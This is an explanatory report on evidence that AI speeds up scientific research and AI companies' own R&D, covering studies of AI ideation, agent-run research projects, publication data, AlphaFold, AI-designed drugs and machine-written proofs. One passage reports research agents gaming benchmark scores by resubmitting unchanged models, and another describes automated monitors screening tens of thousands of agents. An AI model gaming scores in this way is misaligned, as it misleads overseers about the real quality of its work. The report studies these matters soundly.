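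This result drew attention because originality was supposed to be a human strength. But the reviewers had only read proposals. A follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), had 43 researchers each carry out one idea from the first study. The AI system, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had come up with 24 of the ideas, and people had come up with the other 19. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea on one of them. They spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the central method. New reviewers then scored the papers, again without knowing whether the idea came from a person or the AI.

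| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for human ideas on all four measures, and the AI's early advantage disappeared. The human ideas ended up ahead, but that difference is not statistically significant when each project counts once, so the study does not establish that the AI's ideas were worse.

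A less noticed result, which may matter more for research in general, is that experts had trouble recognising good ideas on paper, whether people or the AI had written them. Scores before a project were mostly a weak guide to scores after it, and the AI ideas rated more exciting tended to turn out worse.

### Agents in place of researchers

By 2026, researchers could hand an AI agent a whole project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the papers then reviewed the agent's work as if for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

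The experimenters had good reasons not to use ordinary peer review. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the one that is accepted. The original researchers had spent months on the same question, and the agent could not look up their results because they were not yet public.

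The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven project collaborators who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own first attempts, but dropped them after small tests on weak data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other had to find a way to detect when new data differ from a model's usual data. After trying a few signals from inside the model without success, it concluded that the model's internals contained no useful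 signal, a conclusion the reviewer called "a huge leap".

Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, the agent spent all $3,000 in just over two days but made most of the same mistakes.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the work. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Several of the study's leaders, including Kapoor and Narayanan of *AI as Normal Technology*, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, as the paper states. But the reviews describe basic faults, such as hand-picked data and conclusions that do not follow, which are hard to explain by the reviewers' preferences.

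Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) got much better results from the same model in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Teams of five agents looked for ways to train ten known faults out of small language models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour, received a score on several benchmarks and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

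For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to write a proposal. Together, some of them covered seven of the same faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent cost $4 an hour, while they paid the researchers $150.

They rightly do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers never saw a result and could not revise their ideas, as they would in normal research. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. If all the methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 3 points, the highest of 150 scores would be about 8 points too high, while the highest of four human proposals would be about 3 points too high. Luck cannot explain the whole improvement, however, because the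 AI methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas did not help, but all the agents had first read a survey of existing research, so they were already building on human work.

In an early test on a larger system, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The agent's best attempt scored 65% on an automated test of the ten faults, while the released version scored 72%. The agent was working directly towards that test, so the result does not show that it could have replaced the rest of Anthropic's alignment training.

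Feedback most likely explains the contrast between the two studies. Chen and colleagues' agents could try a method, see a score and keep whatever raised it. No score could measure whether the other agents had answered the research question, so they had to judge for themselves when an approach had failed and what to try instead.

### Which stages still needed people

| Stage | What AI did | What people still did |
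|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Proposed projects on seven given topics (Si and colleagues) | Chose the topics, research questions and benchmarks in every study |
| Designing the study | Found good training methods when it had scores (Chen and colleagues), but gave up good hypotheses too early when it did not (Kirgis and colleagues) | Built the scoring systems and recognised weak designs |
| Executing | Did all the engineering on two computer-based projects (Kirgis and colleagues) | Did all the physical work in the laboratory (Hong and colleagues) |
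| Checking | Found many of the faults that experts found (Kirgis and colleagues) | Decided which faults mattered and whether the result was worth having |

None of these experiments had AI decide what was worth studying. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of automated research, makes a similar distinction, describing AI as reliable on structured tasks but fragile on new ideas, research-level experiments and scientific judgment.

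The evidence on checking is the most mixed. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) describes trials of an AI reviewing tool at two computer science conferences, where 92% of participants found the feedback helpful. Over a third of theory-paper authors found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Both figures rest on authors' opinions, with no comparison group, but authors can usually tell whether a gap in a proof is real.

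The agents in the shadow evaluations also had AI reviewers in their own review process, and these reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to start again. The rejections may not reflect good judgment, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected both.

Chen and colleagues also had to check for cheating, and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, agents resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by luck. A benchmark makes this kind of cheating fairly easy to spot. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research has no such benchmark, so people and agents could both miss serious errors, leaving everyone falsely confident.

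People may also get worse at checking work as they hand more of it to AI. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* cites an experiment with 69 students, researchers and developers in which AI more than doubled the median share of a programming task that participants completed. But their median score on questions about the resulting code fell from 100% to 87.5%.

### From faster tasks to more discoveries

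A gain on one task produces a smaller gain in discoveries, partly because the tasks that AI does not speed up limit the whole project. Extra output at one stage can also be of little use at the next. Suppose a laboratory has 20 ideas a year and can test ten. AI gives it 60 ideas of the same average quality, but it can still test only ten. The laboratory would benefit from the extra ideas if its scientists could pick out the best ones before testing. The follow-up by Si and colleagues suggests that they often cannot, in which case the laboratory would make about as many discoveries as before. Cheap automated testing of the kind Chen and colleagues used would remove this limit, but only in fields where a short experiment gives a reliable answer.

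The experiments also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues' participants finished in August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. Si and colleagues published their follow-up in 2025, about a year after the AI system wrote the ideas. When Kirgis and colleagues released their paper, they were already planning to repeat the work with newer models.

Evidence that AI fails at a task goes out of date faster than evidence that it succeeds. If an agent can repair its own computing environment in 2026, later agents will almost certainly be able to as well, but an agent that gives up on a hypothesis too early shows only what one model did with one set of tools. The 19% slowdown is therefore poor evidence of how AI affects programmers' speed today. The finding that people misjudge their own speed depends less on the model, although nobody has measured it as carefully with newer tools.

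Repeating the same experiment with each generation of models would show how fast the weaknesses are disappearing. Trials that compare people working with and without AI are becoming harder to repeat, because fewer programmers agree to work without it. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or a return to fixed tasks. Shadow evaluations don't need a group working without AI, and every conference provides new unpublished papers to use in them, but each evaluation takes experts days to review.

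## Publications, patents and discoveries since researchers adopted AI

Most controlled experiments on AI in research follow a fairly small group of people for days or weeks. Databases of papers, protein structures and drug trials cover whole fields over many years, so they can help show whether faster work has led to more discoveries. Their main weakness is that scientists chose whether to use AI, and productive scientists may have adopted it first.

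### Three times as many papers

The largest study of this kind is Hao, Xu and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which *Nature* accepted for publication. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to judge from each paper's title and abstract whether the research used AI, counting anything from older machine learning methods to chatbots. They identified about 311,000 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

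Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI took an average of 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 years for the others.

AI is unlikely to explain all of a threefold difference. Rich laboratories with plenty of data will publish more with or without AI, and they can more easily hire people who know how to use it. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, cite research by Yu (2026) that found the most productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt a new AI tool.

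The way a study counts AI users can also make them appear more productive than other scientists. If AI did nothing for productivity and scientists used it in a random 0.75% of papers, someone with ten papers would have about a 7% chance of having used it at least once, and someone with 100 papers would have about a 53% chance. A study that counted anyone with at least one such paper as an AI user would therefore find that AI users publish far more. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage persisted among scientists with similar early careers, which makes a real effect more likely, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause.

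They also found that papers using AI covered a narrower range of topics. They represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar topics lie close together, then measured how far samples of papers spread out. Those that used AI spread out 4.63% less than the others and clustered in areas with abundant data. Papers using AI were less than 1% of the total, so this difference doesn't establish that science as a whole has narrowed. Science would have narrowed only if scientists had given up other topics to work on the ones that suit AI.

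### Easier writing

Chatbots can raise output simply by making papers easier to write. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, published in *Science*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They had a language model rewrite older abstracts, noted which words it favoured, and looked for the same pattern in newer ones. They treated the date of an author's first paper with this pattern as the date the author adopted a language model.

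After authors adopted AI, their output rose relative to that of similar authors who had not. The increase was 36% on a repository used mostly for physics, mathematics and computer science, 53% on one for biology and 60% on one for social science.

This method compares authors with their own earlier output, so it controls for lasting differences in productivity between scientists but not temporary ones. Authors count as adopters only once they post a paper, and someone with several papers nearly finished is more likely to post one this month than someone who has just started a project. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

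Part of the gain is probably real, because it was larger for scientists who are likely to find writing in English harder. Output rose by 43% to 89% for scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions, and by 24% to 46% for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries.

The extra papers were not necessarily good. More complex prose was associated with a better chance of passing peer review among papers written without AI, but a worse chance among those written with it. Editors have therefore lost a crude but quick sign of quality just as they are receiving more papers.

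### A disowned study of new materials

In May 2025, after an internal review, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) disowned a November 2024 paper by a doctoral student there. The paper claimed that an AI tool at a company with more than 1,000 researchers led to 44% more new materials and 39% more patents (The Decoder, 2025). In MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper had thanked, said they had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The figures still circulate, but they are not evidence that AI increased discoveries or patents.

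### What AlphaFold changed

Structural biology is a better place to look for AI's effects, because its main AI tool does one well-defined task and became available to everyone at about the same time. A protein's function depends on its three-dimensional shape, but finding that shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, Google DeepMind released predicted shapes for hundreds of thousands of proteins from its AlphaFold 2 system, and its free database has since grown to more than 200 million predictions.

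Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, matched researchers who built on AlphaFold with similar researchers who did not. The first group submitted experimental structures at a 45 to 49% higher rate but published only 2.5% more papers. Patents were also 23 to 34% more likely to cite work connected with AlphaFold, which is similar to the increase for other recent advances in the field. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab, which carried it out, says it kept full control of the methods and the report.

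Hill and Stein found that the total number of experimental structures hardly changed after AlphaFold's release. That is hard to explain if AlphaFold caused the whole difference in productivity between users and non-users. If half of structural biologists had adopted it and each had become 45% more productive as a result, the total should have risen by more than a fifth. More likely, many of the users would have been unusually productive without it.

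AlphaFold shortened one step of the experiments. In the most common method, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out the protein's shape from the resulting pattern. The last step is much easier if they can start from the known shape of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, researchers working on a protein with no close relative of known shape used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often than others. By the end of the data, the gap was below ten points because they could start from a prediction, though they still had to grow the crystal.

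Hill and Stein also studied research that uses protein structures, and reduced the selection problem by comparing proteins instead of scientists. Only 8% of the roughly 570,000 well-documented proteins they began with already had an experimental structure, so AlphaFold provided much more new information about the rest. After its release, the number of papers on proteins without a known structure grew by 16 to 25% relative to the others, and by 2024 the difference was 35 to 40%. Some of this was probably because researchers shifted their attention between proteins, which the comparison cannot separate from an increase in total research.

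Researchers disagree about whether AlphaFold moved experiments toward unfamiliar proteins:

- Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared about 530,000 proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold could predict with confidence. For fully covered proteins, experimental structures rose by 41% and repeat studies of already solved proteins by 64%, but first structures did not increase.
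- Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, examined trends in about 245,000 experimental structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after the release.

Both could be partly right, because a decline can stop without first structures becoming more common. But Mohnen and Gans also found fewer structures from new protein families, which is hard to reconcile with an expanding frontier. Their result also fits poorly with Hill and Stein's finding that AlphaFold's average confidence in the proteins under study stayed about the same. That average should have risen if experiments had moved strongly toward proteins that AlphaFold predicts well.

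Hill and Stein found no increase through 2024 in early laboratory tests of possible drugs on the proteins that had lacked a known structure, although their estimate is imprecise. They suggest that biologists first have to learn what these proteins do and whether they matter in disease. If so, the drug research may come later.

### AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

A company can also use AI to choose a drug's target or design the molecule. The drug must then pass three stages of human trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety in a small group, Phase 2 is the first real test of whether the drug works in patients, and Phase 3 tests it in many more people.

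The most cited success rates come from the Boston Consulting Group, which in 2024 analysed about two dozen AI-discovered molecules that had reached trials. ProMarket compares these rates with historical ones. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* gives similar figures from the data company PitchBook, but with a lower industry average for Phase 2.

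| Stage | AI-designed drugs | Usual rate in BCG's analysis | Usual rate according to PitchBook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 80–90% | about 50% | 40–65% |
| Phase 2 | about 40% | about 40% | 29% |

Based on BCG's figures, about 34% of AI-designed drugs that enter trials would pass both Phase 1 and Phase 2, compared with 20% of ordinary ones. A company would need to start with about three candidates, instead of five, to get one to Phase 3, which would save a lot of money. Nearly all the improvement comes from Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, so AI seems better at designing molecules that people can tolerate than at finding ones that treat their disease.

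The Phase 2 success rate is uncertain because PitchBook counted only ten completed trials by AI-focused companies. If four of the ten succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The companies may also have begun with well-understood targets, which would raise success rates whether or not AI designed the molecules.

No AI-designed drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), a review by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. The most advanced candidate was Insilico Medicine's rentosertib. According to a paper on rentosertib quoted in the review, AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase 2 trials about as often as other drugs.

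Success rates do not measure how long it takes to develop a drug. AI can shorten the search for a molecule, and fewer failures in Phase 1 mean that developers start over less often, but AI cannot shorten the time researchers must follow patients in a trial.

### Hundreds of proofs at once

AI's output should face the fewest delays in mathematics. Mathematicians don't have to recruit patients or make crystals to test a proof, and a computer can check it if somebody writes it in a suitable formal language.

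On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, arranged in 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and that the average result took computing power equivalent to three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts include claimed proofs of famous conjectures, such as the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to certain problems.

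About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). An OpenAI representative said that about half of the results were published without full verification (Fakti, *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*). Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, leaving 719, and revised 14 others.

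A Lean check is strong evidence that a proof is valid, but people still have to check whether the formal statement means what the paper claims and whether the result is new. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had only found solutions that others had already published, as The Decoder explained in *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

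Experts reached few firm conclusions about the new proofs in the first days after their release. An independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted did not endorse them, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The mathematician Melissa Lee wrote that a senior colleague had tried to read the paper on a problem that had long interested him, but found it so unclear that he would have rejected it immediately as a journal referee. Her account comes from 24 Kanal's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), a Russian-language summary of her essay.

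One reader's difficulty with one paper is weak evidence about whether the other results are correct. But mathematicians also use proofs to learn methods they can apply elsewhere, and a correct proof is less useful for this if nobody can follow it.

### Who found the enzyme system

Anthropic announced a discovery in biology on 23 September 2026. Its scientists had asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours and narrowed the candidates to 20, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual version of the enzyme. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes.

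A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their findings but had shared them with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists could not see them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

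No public evidence shows that Claude used Mestre's work. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic claimed only the pattern beside the enzyme as new and acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme itself. If Claude found the pattern independently, it did in less than a day what Anthropic says could take an experienced scientist weeks or months. That would be impressive even if Mestre found the pattern first, but science would have gained little from finding it again.

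In either case, the episode is weak evidence of a breakthrough, because Anthropic had not published the work in a peer-reviewed journal and nobody had shown what the system does or that it can edit genes.

Two mathematicians similarly accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas in its proposed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI denied this. Such disputes will be hard to settle while scientists share unpublished work with AI systems and only the companies know what the systems were trained on.

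### What still limits the pace of discovery

If OpenAI's results hold up, checking proofs is now a much larger job than finding them, and finding them is no longer the main limit on how many theorems a company can produce. If each of the 372 groups has one main result, about 216 had no machine-checked proof when the company released them. At three hours each, those 216 took the equivalent of 27 days of ChatGPT Pro's computing to produce. If a specialist needed two weeks to check each one, checking them all would take more than eight years of full-time work, and few people are qualified to check any particular result.

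Human checking of proofs may not remain a bottleneck. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports OpenAI's statement that its model took 88 hours to find its Navier–Stokes proof and only another 17 to formalise and verify it. If AI systems can routinely write their proofs in Lean, other systems could build on them without waiting for a referee, though people would still have to decide which theorems are worth proving.

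Physical testing now limits progress in biology, and it will be harder to automate. AlphaFold made protein shapes easy to predict, but biologists still have to find out what the proteins do. Anthropic's agents searched a database in 21 hours, but learning what the system they found does could take far longer in the laboratory. Robots could speed up some experiments, though probably not long clinical trials.

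People also chose the problems in these cases. Anthropic's scientists pointed Claude to a particular kind of enzyme, and OpenAI gave its model problems to solve. AI systems can suggest questions too, but the clustering that Hao and colleagues found is a reason for caution. Scientists who pick problems because AI can solve them may neglect important problems that have little data.

These records mostly describe older AI. Kusumegi and colleagues' data end in mid-2024, and Hill and Stein's study of later research ends the same year, so neither can show what newer research agents have changed. The claims from autumn 2026 involve newer systems, but other scientists have had little time to test the claims. Research on AI may face shorter delays than biology because its experiments run on computers, but researchers can seldom confirm its results as conclusively as a computer can check a mathematical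 proof.

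## What AI companies report about automating their own research

AI research produces models that can help with further AI research. A model that writes better training code or picks better experiments can help its developer finish the next model sooner, and growth models of automated research depend on this feedback. By contrast, a better system for predicting protein shapes helps biologists but does little to help engineers build the next one. AI companies are therefore the most important place to look for self-improvement. They are hard for outsiders to observe, and most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which measure themselves by their own definitions.

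### Code written by Claude

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic counts only lines it can trace to Claude and considers the figure conservative, partly because ordinary software generated some of the other lines. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the share was above 90% by September, citing the company's updated prospectus for its stock market listing.

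The typical engineer also added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. For the third quarter, the prospectus gives an average of more than 45 times the 2024 level, though the two figures may be different kinds of average. The rate at which Anthropic's models improve certainly did not increase 45-fold.

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Some of the new code does work that nobody would otherwise have attempted. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, and Anthropic probably would not have assigned an engineer to it for that long.

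Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated how eight times as much code might affect research. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, provided that each line was as good and as concise as before. The result depends heavily on this condition. If coding is a third of a researcher's work and the elasticity of substitution is one, eight times as much code raises total output by a factor of 8^(1/3), or 2. But if Claude uses twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and the factor falls to about 1.6. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

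Gary Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, objected that Anthropic had demonstrated only faster coding under human control, and that human-level AI will require new ideas. Anthropic answers such objections by arguing that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. It says that in between, researchers mostly enlarge a system, see what breaks and fix it, and that Claude is good at this work.

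If Anthropic is right, automating routine work would speed up progress even without new ideas from AI. But the company also describes new bottlenecks. People have trouble reviewing code as fast as Claude writes it, and staff have many more ideas than they can pursue.

### Running experiments and choosing the next one

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster while passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so real training runs would not speed up nearly as much.

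Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a good next step. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed several models only the work up to that point and had them propose what to do next. Another Claude model, given the outcome of the session, judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

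Claude may still have worse judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly. In a second set of 127 moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, Claude would have the better suggestion about 42% of the time. The judge could also see the results of the researcher's choice but not of Claude's, which nobody had tried. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone, since Anthropic gave the models the same test.

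Claude also judges whether coding sessions succeed. By its count, the success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This rate could be too high if Claude judges leniently, and it can also change when staff give Claude different work.

### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which covers more than coding. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels:

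- AL3: AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- AL4: AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- AL5: AI finds the problem, decides what to do, and develops, tests and deploys a solution with no human involvement.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, based on Slack messages and other internal records.

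The index can rise suddenly even if Claude improves gradually. A task counts as AI-led only after it reaches AL4, so if many tasks were just below that level in February, a modest improvement could have raised them all to AL4.

The 26% figure also measures the share of work Claude does, not how much faster the research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, a project would go 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because people have to check its work.

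Much of the supervision is also automatic. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August, and a monitor screened each action before it was taken. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reached a person.

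### Productive staff and faster progress

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so it should have excluded extra tasks of little value. But staff still had to guess how they would have done without AI, and programmers in METR's controlled trial had been bad at guessing this. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

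*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that by October staff using the newest internal model put the gain at around 12 times, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. These estimates came from informal Slack polls. METR gave them little weight because people had answered with little thought and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

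Anthropic's own estimates of its overall pace were far lower. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It had become less confident in this estimate because its newest models were reaching the maximum scores on its tests.

Later estimates were higher. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compares them with figures from Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports it publishes with new models. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops its own successor.)

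| Estimate | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff poll, March 2026 | Each person's output | about 4 times |
| Anthropic's Risk Report, August 2026 | Pace of research | less than 2 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | Pace of progress | at least 1.5 times |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card, 2026 | Pace of progress | about 1.7 times |
| Slack polls, October 2026 | Each person's output | about 12 times |
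| METR, November 2026 | Growth of benchmark scores | 1.9 times |

METR had access to internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for a model's ability. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's broader estimate for well-specified tasks was about twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

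METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast, though the range is wide enough that a doubling is still quite possible. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and METR's Ajeya Cotra thought that the company had already crossed it. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it might cross the threshold imminently, based on the models it expects to build.

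METR gave several reasons for caution. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could suggest that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace.

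Outsiders cannot check the central evidence because Anthropic removed from the published report most of what METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that explaining the acceleration in detail would reveal commercial secrets and help competitors go faster. METR does not accept payment for such work, but its *Featured Research* page acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have given it access to models and free use of them. METR's study is still better evidence than the staff polls because it compares the models' scores over time instead of asking people how productive they feel.

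The role of computing power is also in dispute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports that sceptics complain about the missing data and attribute Anthropic's progress to spending on computing power. The essay does not settle the question, but both sides could be partly right, since rapid, steady growth in computing power could account for much of the progress but not for its acceleration. METR's statement also does not rule out a contribution from more experimental compute.

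### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI said on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. For every eight-hour day that people worked, agents ran for 3.1 such days, or about 25 hours. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Agents may also run for hours on a task that fails.

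OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. The company also had much more computing power by then, so AI was not the only possible cause. There are signs that agents reduced the wait for technical help, as researchers asked fewer questions in a main support channel and one support team ended its regular help sessions. But OpenAI found that agents still produced very little text about high-level planning, and people set the priorities.

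The evidence on longer tasks is weaker. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. This fits OpenAI's definition of an intern, which allows for human direction, but readers could easily take the company's claim to have reached its goal to mean that agents do days of research alone.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He bases part of his case on OpenAI's figures. He sees little growth in the research that agents can do unaided and thinks AI can still automate only short parts of the research process. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) summarises his argument and a similar one by Theo Jaffee, who notes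 that AI has not fully automated even the smaller tasks.

OpenAI reported that success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. This only partly answers Naam, because the successes include tasks in which people steered the agent. An AI classifier also scored the tasks, and it scored only those with a clear outcome. However, the figure for interventions covers six months, so it may understate what the newest agents can do. Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was speeding up, but he wrote in September, before METR published its results for Anthropic's unreleased models.

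The available benchmarks would not resolve this disagreement either. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that they do not measure how much research companies actually automate, and that models quickly reach the top scores. It would be more useful to measure how long agents can work on real projects before someone has to correct them, with every company using the same definition and outside researchers checking a sample.

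### Decisions to stop training

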